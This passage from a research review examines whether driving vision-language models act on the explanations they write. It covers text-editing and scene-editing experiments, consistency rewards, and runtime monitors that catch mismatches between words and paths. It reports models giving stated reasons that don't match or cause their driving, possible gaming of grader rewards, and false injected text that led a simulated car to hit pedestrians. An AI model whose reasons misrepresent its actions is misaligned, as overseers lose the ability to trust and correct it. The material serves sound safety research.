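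NVIDIA calls AlpaJudge "human-calibrated". The best evidence for this is an experiment in which the company used judge scores as training rewards and then had people rate the results. Training with AlpaJudge raised the automatic score by 10.2% and the human rating by 11.4%, 雷峰网 reports. A baseline reward raised the automatic score by more, 13.4%, but the human rating by only 1.8%. This is a single comparison of averages, so it doesn't show how often AlpaJudge and a person agree about an individual explanation.

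The baseline's result is a familiar problem for judges that work without a reference. In *Scrutinizing the Scrutinizer*, Nagori (2026) used low-compute proxies for such judges' criteria to train models that answer questions from retrieved documents. Many of the models learned to copy the documents word for word, which a judge would rate as highly faithful to the source. Their accuracy on one medical benchmark averaged 0.21, down from 0.51 before training.

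### DriveBench and the black image

If an explanation describes what is in front of the car, it should get worse when the camera fails. Xie and colleagues built DriveBench to test this. They took 200 frames from the DriveLM dataset, with 1,261 questions about what other road users were doing, what they would do next, what the car should do and how it was moving. They damaged the images in 15 ways, including fog, darkness, water on the lens, motion blur and lost frames. In a further condition, the images were completely black, so the models had only the text of the question.

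Twelve vision-language models took the test, and GPT-3.5 marked their answers out of 100 using detailed rubrics. These are some of the scores for planning questions:

| Model | Clean images | Damaged images | Black images |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 75.8 | 75.4 | 73.2 |
| DriveLM | 68.7 | 67.6 | 65.2 |
| Qwen2-VL, 72 billion parameters | 61.3 | 63.1 | 53.4 |
| Dolphins | 52.9 | 53.8 | 61.0 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 45.3 | 44.4 | 27.6 |

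GPT-4o's score fell by less than three points without images, and Dolphins, a model fine-tuned for driving, scored higher without images than with them. People depended more on the images, and their score for choosing how the car itself was moving fell from 69.5 with clean images to 54.1 with damaged ones, while GPT-4o's fell only from 45.4 to 44.3.

Besides the grading by a language model, the questions themselves helped models score well without seeing the images. On multiple-choice questions about other road users, where guessing gives about 33%, GPT-4o answered 59.0% correctly with clean images and 59.5% with black ones. The questions often named the camera and the object's coordinates, from which a model can guess what the object is likely to be doing. Open questions about planning may be even easier to answer without the images. For example, if the question is which actions could cause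 a collision, "sudden speeding up" is a plausible answer in almost any traffic.

The pattern had exceptions. DriveLM's score for predicting other road users fell from 44.3 to 4.7 with black images, and that of the larger Qwen2-VL fell from 49.4 to 5.6, although only 61 questions covered this task. All the models are at least two years old, so the results are a poor guide to what current models do. They are better evidence about the grading, because a grader that gives 73 points to an answer based on a black image isn't measuring whether the answer depends on the image.

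One scene had a red light ahead, but water on the lens hid much of the view. Three general-purpose models listed traffic lights or signals among the important objects and scored between 58 and 60. According to Xie and colleagues, most of the answers were guesses from general knowledge, because they named signals and pedestrians that were not visible in the images. When a question mentioned the damage to the image, accuracy usually fell, and some models replied that they couldn't tell. Scores also depended on what information the grader had. It gave one answer 86 points with only the rubric and the correct answer, 65 with the question added, and 60 with a description of the object added as well.

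### The same mark for two different planners

In the invented example, models A and B both write "the light is red" and stop, but only A relies on its text. BLEU, Lingo-Judge and both versions of AlpaJudge would give them the same marks. Even AlpaJudge's action score only checks that the words fit the manoeuvre, which they do for both models. DriveBench comes closer because it changes the model's input to test whether the answer depends on the image, but it doesn't test whether the driving depends on the answer.

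A high score therefore shows that an explanation agrees with a reference or satisfies a judge, but the stated reason may not have caused the action. *VLADriveBench* reports the quality of a model's reasoning separately from that reasoning's causal effect on the trajectory, which it measures by intervening on the reasoning.

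## Does the car act on the reason it gives?

A researcher can tell models like A and B apart only by intervening. One way is to change the words but not the scene, as in the swap of "red" for "green". The other is to change the scene, for instance by removing an object from the camera images, and let the model write a new explanation and plan a new trajectory.

Changing the text tests whether it influences the trajectory, while changing the scene tests whether the text and the trajectory both respond to what the text names. A model might update both correctly even if its text had no effect on its driving, because each could respond to the scene separately.

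### Training without reasons, images or background

An indirect approach is to leave something out during training and see whether the model drives worse. *More Than Meets the Eye?* (Song, Huai and colleagues, 2025) introduces DriveMind, a dataset built for this purpose, with about 50,000 samples from nuPlan's recorded drives covering 61 kinds of scenario. Each sample keeps the camera images, the background text, the reasoning and the next three seconds of the trajectory separate. The background text, which the paper calls priors, gives the car's current speed, its movements over the past three seconds and the next point on its route. GPT-4.1 wrote the reasoning after seeing the path the human driver went on to take, but was told not to mention that path.

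The researchers then trained versions of Qwen2.5-VL, an open model with 7 billion parameters. The open-loop score compares the model's planned path with the human driver's, and the closed-loop score measures how well the model drives a simulated car. Both scores range from 0 to 100.

| Images | Background text | Reasoning | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score | Average error over 3 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
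| Yes | Yes | Yes | 92.56 | 92.38 | 0.33 m |
| Yes | Yes | No | 92.58 | 92.60 | 0.33 m |
| No | Yes | No | 92.92 | 92.54 | 0.32 m |
| Yes | No | Yes | 54.56 | 79.19 | 2.26 m |

Only leaving out the background text seriously harmed planning. These results are the basis for Song and colleagues' view that the reasoning is a byproduct, which they call the Reasoning–Planning Decoupling Hypothesis. They propose that the models take a shortcut by planning mostly from the background text.

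They looked for the shortcut inside a version of the model trained further with reinforcement learning. While this version wrote its reasoning, its last layer gave 11.5% of its attention to the images. While it wrote the trajectory, that layer gave less than 2% to the images, 27% to the background text and 19% to the model's own reasoning. The 19% isn't negligible, and attention weights are uncertain evidence of influence.

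A more direct test put a false sideways speed into the background text. In 300 scenarios, a false sideways speed of one tenth of the car's speed moved the end of the planned path by 5.9 metres on average, 2.17 times as far as that sideways speed would explain. For a car travelling at 10 metres per second, it would explain a shift of 3 metres in three seconds. In one scene, the model's text correctly stated that the car should stay stopped for a red light and pedestrians, but the planned path swerved sideways.

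This is strong evidence that these models rely on a shortcut, but the test also rewards that shortcut unusually well. The closed-loop score covers collisions, leaving the road, progress, driving direction, time to collision, speed limits and comfort. It has no term for running a red light, so a car that can't see the light loses points for running it only if something else goes wrong. Song and colleagues regard the high scores of the model without images as a sign of weak evaluation.

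Manalu and colleagues object that comparing separately trained models can't show whether any one of them uses the text it writes. Song and colleagues test this in the current version of their paper by replacing the decision in the model's reasoning with an incompatible one from another scenario. The scores hardly changed, at 92.39 and 92.17. But the open-loop score counts a three-second path as a miss only if it strays more than six metres from the human driver's, so it would not detect a smaller reaction.

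### Five ways to change the sentence

Manalu and colleagues measured how a model's plan changes when they edit its text. They tested four finished models, AutoVLA, ORION, Alpamayo-R1 and Alpamayo 1.5, whose text reaches the planner by different routes. They used 799 scenes from DriveLM and 349 from PhysicalAI-AV, NVIDIA's public collection of recorded drives. In each scene, they let the model write its text, replaced that text with an edited version, and had the model plan again from the same images and random seed. The table shows what each edit would do to a sentence about a red light.

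| Edit | What replaces "Stop because the light is red" |
|---|---|
| Delete | Nothing |
| Filler | Dots and line breaks of the same length |
| Swap | A decision from another scene, such as "Speed up to follow the car ahead" |
| Mistake | A language model's rewrite with a different decision, such as "Keep going because the light is green" |
| Negate | A template that reverses the decision, such as "Nothing is in the way, so keep the current speed" |

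A model might also react to unfamiliar wording whatever its meaning. As a control, the researchers had a language model paraphrase the original text without changing the decision. If d is the average distance between the new trajectory and the one planned from the model's own text, the effect of an edit is

Δ = d(edit) − d(paraphrase)

For example, if a false decision moves the path by 0.9 metres and a harmless paraphrase moves it by 0.3, Δ is 0.6 metres. The results below are averages in metres over three random seeds. For comparison, the last column gives the change when the researchers blanked the cameras.

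| Model and scenes | Delete | Filler | Swap | Mistake | Negate | Cameras blanked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 0.450 | 0.393 | 0.012 | 0.196 | 0.016 | 2.37 |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.667 | 0.440 | 0.112 | 0.261 | 0.037 | 2.58 |
| ORION, DriveLM | 0.178 | 0.194 | 0.022 | −0.018 | 0.107 | 2.41 |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.219 | 0.027 | 0.070 | 0.483 | 0.101 | 3.24 |
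| Alpamayo 1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.005 | 0.098 | 0.475 | 0.639 | 0.600 | 3.28 |

Removing the text changed the paths of AutoVLA and ORION more than replacing it with false text did. ORION's result for "mistake" is slightly negative, which means that text giving the opposite decision moved its path no more than a paraphrase did. These two models seem to depend on having some text in the usual place, but its content has little effect on where they go.

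In Alpamayo 1.5, by contrast, all three false decisions changed the car's path, while deleting the text changed it no more than a paraphrase did. Deleting the text could have little effect even if the model uses it, because the red lamp in the image and the word "red" may each be enough to make the car brake, like the red light and the pedestrian earlier. A false sentence can therefore mislead this model even though it can plan without one.

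### Is 0.64 metres a lot?

The largest effect in the table is 0.639 metres, for Alpamayo 1.5 with a mistaken decision. That is about 19% of the 3.28-metre response to blanked cameras. Manalu and colleagues conclude that the reasoning is only weakly coupled to the driving.

The yardstick makes that conclusion hard to assess. A model with blanked cameras faces an input very unlike its training data, and how far its path moves depends on what it happens to do without images. The edits also imply path changes of very different sizes. Many Alpamayo sentences describe a small sideways nudge, and a car that followed a false nudge perfectly might move half a metre, which is 15% of 3.28 metres. A false decision about a traffic light would change the path much more. If a car travelling at 10 metres per second should brake at 2 metres per second squared but keeps going, its path over the next 6.4 seconds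 differs from the correct one by 13.5 metres on average.

An average of 0.64 metres could therefore come from a slight shift in every scene, or from a complete reversal in about one scene in 20 and no reaction in the rest, which would be far more dangerous. A better yardstick would be how far the path moves when the edited text is true. For example, researchers could compare the effect of the word "green" at a red light with the effect of a real green light.

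Small changes can also add up, because a car replans many times a minute. *VLADriveBench* shows this in CARLA, a driving simulator, by replacing Alpamayo 1.5's text on an empty road with a statement about a car ahead. The false text shortened the distance the model planned to cover in the next two seconds by 0.39 metres. When it was repeated at every step, the simulated car had travelled 20.1 metres less than normal after 5.9 seconds. Text that called for acceleration lengthened the planned distance by 0.08 metres, so the model responded to the words' meaning. As a check, the researchers reinserted the model's own text by the same procedure, and the planned paths did not change.

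ORION responded to words in the simulator too, but not to their meaning. One of its own texts about braking shortened its three-second path by an average of 0.437 metres. The same words in random order shortened it by 0.429 metres, and the word "depicts" repeated shortened it by 0.846 metres. An engineer who had only replaced one sensible text with another might have concluded that ORION was acting on its reasons.

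### Should a car obey a false sentence?

In all these edits, the new text contradicts the camera images. If the text reads "the light is green" but the light is red, a good driver would ignore the text. A small Δ could therefore indicate a safe planner. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey of reasoning in driving models, proposes that the action should stay stable when someone alters irrelevant text, but a false statement about a traffic light is relevant.

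*VLADriveBench* also found that a model that does act on its text can act on mistakes in it. The study put an obstacle on a simulated road and repeatedly told Alpamayo 1.5 that the road was clear and that it should accelerate. With its own text, the model always stopped. With the false text, it hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four trials and a pedestrian in the middle of the lane in three out of four, but it never hit a stopped car that filled the lane. There were only four trials for each obstacle, and Alpamayo had not trained on CARLA's artificial images, which probably made it depend more on the text than it would on a real road.

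Whether a planner should follow a false sentence is a separate question from whether its sentence explains its driving. If a model overrides its text whenever the text conflicts with the camera images, the images are at least part of the reason for what it does, even when the text is right. The strictest standard, which *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* calls mechanistic faithfulness, allows the scene to affect the action only through the reasoning. None of the four models is built that way. A concept bottleneck such as CW-Net's does route the choice of trajectory through its scores, but nothing in that choice can then correct a wrong score.

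Editing the text would be more informative when the images leave the decision open. If the car could reasonably either pass a parked van now or wait for a gap, a text edited to favour waiting wouldn't contradict the images, so a planner that used its text should wait.

### Taking the truck out of the picture

In their test of the scene, Manalu and colleagues used image-editing software to erase the object described as relevant in the model's text. They prepared 157 such cases for Alpamayo 1.5, 164 for Alpamayo-R1 and 104 for AutoVLA. Erasing a car can leave behind its shadow or the glow of its brake lights, so they chose a tool that also removes these traces and discarded images in which the object was still recognisable. Each model then generated a new text and a new path.

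The new texts no longer cited the missing object, but the planned paths did not always match the new texts. In one scene, Alpamayo 1.5 first wrote that it would nudge right because a stopped truck was blocking the left of its lane. Without the truck, it wrote that it would nudge left because of a vehicle entering from the right, but its planned path stayed about the same. Manalu and colleagues found such mismatches by inspecting the outputs and do not report how often they occurred.

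If the text stops mentioning a truck once it is edited out, the model is describing the images it receives. A commentator with no access to the planner would do the same, so this result is compatible with pure rationalisation. The unchanged path is also ambiguous, because the researchers edited the images but kept the record of the car's recent movements. If the car had spent two seconds slowing down for the truck, that slowing would still be in the record. A planner that relied on the record, as Song and colleagues' models did, might keep braking after the truck was removed.

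Priyadershi and Frtunikj disturbed Alpamayo-R1's sensor inputs and checked whether its text and path changed together. *Drive the Thoughts* (Yu, Feng and Elbaum, 2026) reports their finding that the path deviated 5.3 times as much when the text also changed. A change in the text may therefore be a useful warning, but it may not have caused the change in path, because a disturbance strong enough to alter one could alter the other directly.

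### Left in words, right on the road

Manalu and colleagues also checked the models' unedited output. For every scene in which the text committed the car to going left or right, they recorded whether the planned path ended to the left or right of the car's starting line.

| Model and scenes | Path ended on the stated side | Typical gap between "left" and "right" endpoints |
|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 187 of 202 (93%) | 7.06 m |
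| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 66 of 74 (89%) | Not reported |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 59 of 121 (49%) | 0.27 m |
| Alpamayo 1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 71 of 155 (46%) | 0.01 m |

On this measure, the Alpamayo models did no better than a coin toss. But the endpoint is a poor measure of a small manoeuvre. At 10 metres per second, a car covers 64 metres in the 6.4 seconds that Alpamayo 1.5 plans ahead. On a right-hand bend with a radius of 300 metres, the road itself takes the car about

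64² ÷ (2 × 300) = 6.8 metres

to the right. If the text promises a nudge to the left and the car moves half a metre left within its lane, it still ends up 6.3 metres to the right, and the test counts a contradiction. A car that nudges left around a parked truck may also have returned to the middle of its lane before the path ends. If bends decided most of the endpoints, the agreement would be close to 50% however well the car kept its promises. AutoVLA's gap of seven metres suggests that its "left" and "right" mostly referred to full turns, which an endpoint measures well.

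Yu and colleagues also point out that a curve can look like a lane change in raw coordinates. They had people compare Alpamayo 1.5's text with its trajectory in reconstructed road scenes. Among 100 sentences that the annotators had judged reliable, the trajectory carried out the stated manoeuvre in 74. This test differs from the one that gave 46%, because it includes decisions about speed and leaves out sentences that were wrong about the scene. The result still suggests that 46% greatly understates how often the model does what it writes. However, a mismatch in 26 of 100 cases is a lot for an explanation that people are supposed to rely on.

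### The same sentence with different paths

A sentence may also be too vague to determine the action. In *Say the Same, Act Differently*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave Alpamayo's sentences to a separate language model, which predicted from the words alone whether the car's planned path would bring it to a stop within 6.4 seconds. The model was right for 84.3% of 1,181 clips. Always answering "no" would have been right for 75.5%, because only 24.5% of the paths ended in a stop.

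The clips shared just 258 different sentences, and 36.9% of the clips had a sentence that also appeared with the opposite outcome. The most common sentence, about keeping distance from the vehicle ahead, appeared with 245 clips, in which the planned travel distance ranged from 10 to 208 metres. These differences aren't necessarily contradictions, since keeping distance can require stopping in a queue or driving fast on an open road.

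Feng and colleagues then looked inside the model for the point at which text and action could part. Alpamayo's trajectory decoder uses the internal numbers behind each word, and many different sets of numbers produce the same word. The researchers calculated the direction d in which a small change to these numbers would move the trajectory most. They also calculated the two directions that most affect how strongly the model favours its current words, and measured the overlap as

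ρ = ‖Pd‖ ÷ ‖d‖

where P keeps only the part of d that lies along the two text directions. If the same changes moved words and path, ρ would be 1. Over 200 clips it averaged 0.0187, or 1.87%.

In a space with thousands of dimensions, almost any direction has little in common with two others, so this figure is less striking than it looks. A random direction overlapped by 0.98%. Changing the numbers and measuring both outputs gives better evidence. For a change of the same size, the direction found for the trajectory moved the planned path at least 44 times as far as the text directions did, and it changed the probabilities of the words far less.

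Feng and colleagues altered the camera images in 154 scenes. In 52.6% of them, the model planned a new collision while its sentence stayed the same word for word, so a supervisor who read only the sentence would have had no warning. The researchers designed the images with full access to the model, so the rate doesn't apply to ordinary driving.

### Matching words and effective words

A model's text can match its driving while having little effect on it. AutoVLA usually goes in the direction it states, but its path barely changes when someone reverses the decision in its text. Its navigation instruction and images could be producing both the text and the turn. *VLADriveBench* found the same pattern in ORION, whose stated intention to speed up, hold speed or slow down agreed with its driving at least 74% of the time in every kind of scene. Alpamayo 1.5's text had a stronger effect on its driving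 than ORION's did, even though its agreement fell as low as 13% on the approach to a stopped car. This was partly because it had braked early and still stated an intention to slow down when it was already barely moving.

The studies agree that none of the tested models drives by its text alone and that the text's meaning has little influence in ORION. Manalu and colleagues found the same for AutoVLA on both sets of scenes. For Alpamayo 1.5, two of the three editing studies found that meaning matters, but *CausalDriveBench* did not. It tested five different inserted texts on a scene with a green light, including one saying that the signal had turned red and the car had to brake at once. None of them affected the model's path.

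That result comes from a single scene. Puzzlingly, the text still had no effect on the path when the researchers hid both the images and the car's recent movements, which left the planner with little else to use. The model may not use its text in such scenes, or the inserted words may never have reached the trajectory decoder. The consistent effects in hundreds of scenes and in repeated simulator runs are better evidence that Alpamayo 1.5 does use its text to some extent.

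Alpamayo-R1 falls in between. In Manalu and colleagues' test it reacted clearly to only one of the three false decisions, and *VLADriveBench* measured effects three to five times weaker than for Alpamayo 1.5. Both papers describe the R1 model they tested as trained without reinforcement learning. NVIDIA's own paper uses reinforcement learning to make R1's text and trajectory agree, so these results may not apply to the model in that paper. Manalu and colleagues treat reinforcement learning as the only difference between R1 and 1.5, but according to *VLADriveBench*, 1.5 also has a stronger vision-language model and more training data. Any of these three differences could explain why the text affects the trajectory more in 1.5.

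## Can training or checks while driving make words and motion agree?

Manalu and colleagues tested a version of Alpamayo-R1 that had not gone through the last stage of NVIDIA's training, in which reinforcement learning rewards the model when its text and trajectory agree. For each scene, the model produces several outputs, each with a text and a trajectory. Software scores them, and training makes the high-scoring outputs more likely.

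### Three rewards for one output

According to *Alpamayo-R1*, the total reward has three parts. For one of them, a large reasoning model, such as DeepSeek-R1, compares the text with the scene's label and scores it from 0 to 5. A 5 means the behaviour and the causes fully match the label, and a 0 means the text contradicts the label or is unrelated to it.

Software converts the trajectory into basic movements such as "gentle decelerate" or "steer left" and extracts the intended behaviour from the text. The reward for agreement is 1 if the two match in both speed and steering, and 0 if they don't or if the software can't interpret the text. The rest of the reward penalises collisions, jerky motion and distance from the human driver's path.

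What counts is how an output compares with the others for the same scene. If r_i is the total reward of output i and r̄ is the average, then A_i = r_i − r̄, and the output gets the weight

w_i = exp(βA_i) ÷ Σ_j exp(βA_j)

If β = 1 and four outputs at a red light score 2, 1, 1 and 0, their weights are 0.53, 0.20, 0.20 and 0.07. Training pushes the model towards each output in proportion to its weight, with a penalty for moving too far from the earlier model.

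The agreement reward checks the stated action but not the stated cause. A car that brakes to a halt earns a reward of 1 for "Stop because the light is red", and it earns the same for "Stop because a pedestrian is crossing" even if the crossing is empty. Only the reasoning score checks the cause, by comparing the text with a label that gives a human driver's reasons.

NVIDIA tested combinations of these rewards on a model with 0.5 billion parameters:

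| Rewards | Trajectory error | Reasoning score | Agreement | Close encounters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.12 m | 3.1 | 0.62 | 6.9% |
| Reasoning | 2.19 m | 4.5 | 0.53 | 5.8% |
| Reasoning, agreement | 1.92 m | 4.5 | 0.85 | 6.2% |
| Reasoning, agreement, safety | 1.94 m | 4.4 | 0.83 | 3.7% |

Reasoning quality rose from 3.1 to 4.5, a reported gain of 45%, and consistency rose from 0.62 to 0.85, a reported gain of 37%. Rewarding reasoning alone made the model's text sound better but match its driving less often. Adding the agreement reward also reduced the trajectory error, likely because the reasoning reward had moved the text closer to the human driver's decision and the agreement reward then moved the path closer to the text.

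The scores for reasoning and agreement come from the same kinds of grader that supplied the rewards, so the model may partly have learned to produce outputs that those graders score highly. Yu and colleagues rebuilt the matching software from NVIDIA's description and compared it with human judgements of 100 outputs from Alpamayo 1.5. The rebuilt software caught only 9 of the 26 mismatches and wrongly flagged 13 of the 74 outputs that matched. NVIDIA's original may work better, but if it doesn't, some of the rise to 0.85 could come from phrases that the software happens to recognise.

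The agreement reward can make the path depend on the words, but it doesn't have to. A model might always stop at a certain junction but write "keep going" in one output out of ten, and that output would lose the reward. Training can fix this by teaching the planner to follow the text or by teaching the model never to write "keep going" there, and both solutions earn the full reward. The AlpaJudge scores that NVIDIA used as rewards for Alpamayo 2 Edge also allow either solution.

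### Better paths without better reasons

In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues examined whether reinforcement learning improves a model's text along with its driving. They ran two saved versions of an Alpamayo model, one from before reinforcement learning and one from after, on 200 samples. An annotator judged whether the two texts differed in substance and whether each fitted the scene. The researchers also recorded which version planned the more accurate path, sideways and along the road.

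The later version's sideways accuracy improved most reliably when its text was also better. But it often planned better when both texts were equally wrong about the scene, and sometimes when the earlier version had the better text. Foutter and colleagues call the link between reasoning and driving inconclusive, which is fair because some categories contain few of the 200 samples. The planner may also have learned to use the images better, so better paths with unchanged text don't prove that it ignores its text.

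### Five links from image to path

Foutter and colleagues distinguish two standards of faithfulness. Mechanistic faithfulness requires the car's plan to follow the words even when someone changes them. If a researcher overwrites "keep lane" with "turn right", the car has to plan a right turn, whatever the images show. Behavioural faithfulness requires only that the parts of an output are consistent with each other, so a judge can assess it without intervening.

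Their ideal model is a chain in which each stage depends only on the one before:

p(a, z | o) = p(z₁ | o) p(z₂ | z₁) p(z₃ | z₂) p(a | z₃)

Here o is what the model observes, z₁ its description of the scene, z₂ its justification, z₃ its stated action and a the trajectory. The behavioural test checks five pairs:

| Pair | What would break it at a red light |
|---|---|
| Images and description | The description mentions a green light |
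| Description and justification | The description mentions only the light, but the justification is a pedestrian |
| Justification and stated action | The justification calls for a stop, but the stated action is to keep the speed |
| Stated action and trajectory | The stated action is to stop, but the path continues through the junction |
| Justification and trajectory | The justification is to wait behind the line, but the path stops beyond it |

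An output passes only if all five pairs are consistent. Foutter and colleagues prove that a mechanistically faithful model would always pass, given a perfect judge, but that a model can pass without being mechanistically faithful.

Model B from the earlier example shows why, because it works out its words and its braking separately from the same image. The two can match at every junction and pass all five checks, yet the model would still brake if someone changed "red" to "green" in its words.

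The other half of the result depends on what "consistent" means. A car might mistake a red shop sign for a traffic light, write "the light is red", and brake because of that text. The text gives the real cause of the braking, but the first pair fails because there is no red light. Training against such failures usefully makes descriptions more accurate, but not necessarily more faithful to the real cause of the car's actions. The ideal chain is also too strict for a practical planner, which needs the distance to the stop line as well as the stated action.

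### Pinocchio as a reward

Foutter and colleagues trained a critic, Pinocchio, to check the five pairs. It is a vision-language model with 4 billion parameters that takes one pair and outputs the probability c that the pair is consistent. Gemini 3.1 Pro labeled the training examples, which included reasoning written for human drives, a driving model's outputs, and outputs with deliberate errors. On 100 outputs that four people also judged, Gemini agreed with the majority 87% to 95% of the time, depending on the pair. Pinocchio's balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to consistent and inconsistent examples, was between 78% and 94%.

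Apart from a small term for correct formatting, the reward for an output is

−ADE + Σ log c

with the sum running over the five pairs. A link that Pinocchio considers 90% likely to be consistent costs only 0.11, but one at 10% costs 2.30. The researchers trained a planner on about 100,000 scenes from the United States and tested it on about 20,000 from Germany:

| Main reward | Trajectory error | All five pairs consistent | Images and description | Justification and trajectory |
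|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.12 m | 27.7% | 48.0% | 43.2% |
| Trajectory accuracy | 4.17 m | 43.4% | 51.7% | 59.1% |
| Similarity to reference reasoning | 4.28 m | 57.5% | 76.9% | 64.8% |
| Pinocchio | 4.32 m | 61.4% | 69.2% | 71.1% |

Pinocchio produced the most consistent outputs, but its trajectory error was about 4% higher than with training for trajectory accuracy alone. It beat the reference-based reward on consistency by 3.9 percentage points in Germany and 2.4 on new scenes from the United States. Part of this lead may come from the grading, because Gemini both labelled Pinocchio's training data and scored the results. Almost four in ten of Pinocchio's outputs still contained a broken link.

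Another version of the model was trained with a reward based on interventions, in which the software swapped in reasoning from stored outputs. This reward is a more direct way to make the path depend on the text. The model's consistency was 43.9%, about the same as with the trajectory reward. That doesn't mean the swaps failed, because a consistency score can't show whether the path depends on the text, as model B demonstrates.

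The researchers also used Gemini to add hazards to 66 German scenes, including fires, oncoming vehicles in the wrong lane and falling cyclists. The planner trained with Pinocchio changed its path appropriately in 31.8% of them, compared with 15.4% for Alpamayo 1.5. It responded to the hazard and correctly gave it as the reason in 7.6%, compared with 4.6%. The paper's claim of a 1.6-fold improvement is based on this difference, which is five scenes against three. In the other 16 scenes where the Pinocchio planner reacted appropriately, its text did not properly explain the reaction. None of the models had trained on AI-generated images, and Foutter and colleagues treat the results as indicating only the direction of the effect.

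### Teaching the planner with paths nobody drove

To make a planner depend on words, developers need examples in which the same scene appears with different words and different paths. Zhang, Shum and Breckon (2026), in *Commit2Drive*, prove that recordings of human driving alone don't reward this dependence. Let P(x, c) be the path that a planner chooses for scene x and stated decision c, and let c*(x) be the human driver's decision. Each recorded scene comes with only that one decision. So for any planner P, there is another,

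P′(x, c) = P(x, c*(x))

which ignores the decision it receives and makes exactly the same training error. A network may still learn to use the words, as Alpamayo 1.5 does to some extent, but the training error gives it no reason to.

*SimLingo* (2025) presents a camera-only driving model trained partly on a task called Action Dreaming. Software simulates different ways to continue from a scene and pairs them with instructions, so the model can learn that "slow down" and "speed up" lead to different paths. When Zhang and colleagues instructed the released model to stop, slow down or speed up, it complied 94% to 100% of the time. When they replaced the model's own commentary with a different decision, its path followed the new decision on only 32% of frames. The simulated alternatives had been paired with instructions but not with the model's commentary, so the model learned to follow instructions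 much better than its own commentary.

*Counterfactual VLA* trains a model to correct its stated actions before it drives. The researchers ran an earlier version of the model twice on each scene, once with its own stated actions and once with actions derived from the human driver's path. They kept a scene if the driver's actions brought the model's path closer to the driver's and the original error was more than half a metre. A larger model then wrote a paragraph on why the stated actions were worse than the driver's and how to change them. The researchers used about 200,000 such examples to train the model to write its own corrections, which it can skip in easy scenes.

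The finished model's trajectories were up to 17.6% more accurate than those of a version without stated actions, and 9% more accurate than those of a version that states actions but doesn't revise them. The second comparison better measures what revision adds. The replacement runs are also evidence that the path depends on the stated action, although the researchers selected scenes in which the replacement helped. There is less evidence that the explanatory paragraph matters. The larger model already had the driver's plan when it wrote the training examples, and the accuracy gains don't show that the paragraph causes the changes to the draft.

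### A decision that the planner has to carry out

Commit2Drive trains the planner to follow the model's stated decision. The model chooses whether the car should stop, slow down, keep its speed or accelerate, and adds a target such as "stop within 16 m". A lookup table converts this commitment into a numerical code for the planner. A fixed rule can then infer the decision from the planned path. For example, a path counts as a stop if the planned speed after three seconds is below 0.5 metres per second.

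For each recorded scene, software keeps the human driver's route but changes the speed to create a path for every other decision. It then removes paths that hit other road users or break a traffic rule. Suppose a car is moving at 10 metres per second and a red light's stop line is 30 metres ahead. Accelerating is forbidden, and so is keeping the speed, because the line is closer than 3 × 10 + 5 = 35 metres. If the human driver slowed down, the training data can include the driver's path for "slow down" and a generated path for "stop", in which the car halts within about 12 metres. Both paths start from the same scene, so the planner can get both right only by using the stated decision.

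Zhang and colleagues compared their model with SimLingo and with MindDrive, which theirs builds on. The first two columns of results come from the same ten simulated routes. The last column comes from separate tests in which the researchers replaced the stated decision.

| Model | Planned path contradicts stated decision | Actual motion contradicts stated decision | Path follows replaced decision |
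|---|---|---|---|
| MindDrive | 80.1% | 80.2% | 27% to 30% |
| SimLingo | 59.6% | 19.4% | 32% |
| Commit2Drive | 1.8% | 52.4% | At least 99% |

The last column is strong evidence that Commit2Drive's plans depend on its stated decisions. The alternative paths made most of the difference, since without them the path followed every replaced decision on only 32.4% of frames. The dependence didn't make the car drive worse. It completed 55.9% of 220 routes, compared with 46.6% for MindDrive in the researchers' own run and 55.1% in MindDrive's published results.

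But the car's motion still contradicted the stated decision more than half the time, because the model makes a new plan at every step and may replace "slow down" with "keep speed" a moment later. SimLingo's commentary would seem more accurate to a passenger, who sees the motion but not the plans, even though SimLingo's plans depend far less on its commentary.

A commitment also gives the car's next action but not the reason for it. The reason can come from the perception software, which reports facts such as "Traffic light: red, affects ego". Fixed rules use these facts to exclude some decisions, and can also set the decision directly. In a test with one rule for red lights and another for collision hazards, the planner carried out the rule's decision in 7,372 of 7,375 steps. At those steps, an engineer can trace the stop to the rule and the reported fact that triggered it, although the report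 could be wrong. With the rules, the driving score on the ten routes fell slightly, from 53.1 to 51.6.

### Catching a mismatch on the road

Training makes mismatches rarer but can't rule them out. Commit2Drive's fixed rule could detect the remaining ones while the car drives, though Zhang and colleagues didn't use it this way in their tests. Free-form sentences are harder to check, so Yu and colleagues had a language model score from 1 to 5 how well the sentence matched the planned positions.

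Adding the car's distance from the centre of its lane made this monitor more accurate. In one case, Alpamayo 1.5's explanation described a nudge left around a trash bin, but its path ended 6.6 metres to the right of straight ahead. The road curved right, and the car had moved left within its lane, from 0.96 metres right of centre to 0.54 metres left of it. With Claude Opus 5.5 as the judge, the lane information raised the mismatches caught from 18 to 21 out of 26 and cut false alarms from 15 to 4 among the 74 matching outputs.

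The speed of these checks is a problem because the driving model makes a new plan every tenth of a second. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash typically took 3.75 seconds to check one plan, and a small model running locally took about 30 seconds. A judge that returns probabilities instead of writing text took a tenth of a second, but it raised 22 false alarms.

A mismatch between text and path is a useful but incomplete warning of danger. Nine of the 100 outputs had unsafe paths, and seven of those paths contradicted their text. The most accurate monitor flagged all seven, along with 18 of the 91 safe paths. The other two unsafe paths matched their text, so even a perfect consistency monitor would have missed them.

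The response to an alarm should depend on how reliable the alarm is. If the monitor flags only the clearest contradictions, 77% to 88% of its alarms are correct, but it catches at most 42% of mismatches. Yu and colleagues suggest this setting for disruptive responses such as a fallback manoeuvre, and a more sensitive one for saving plans to review later. The car could also wait for two alarms in a row before responding. With the small local judge, this raised the share of correct alarms from 58% to 88%, but cut the share of mismatches caught from 88% to 60%.

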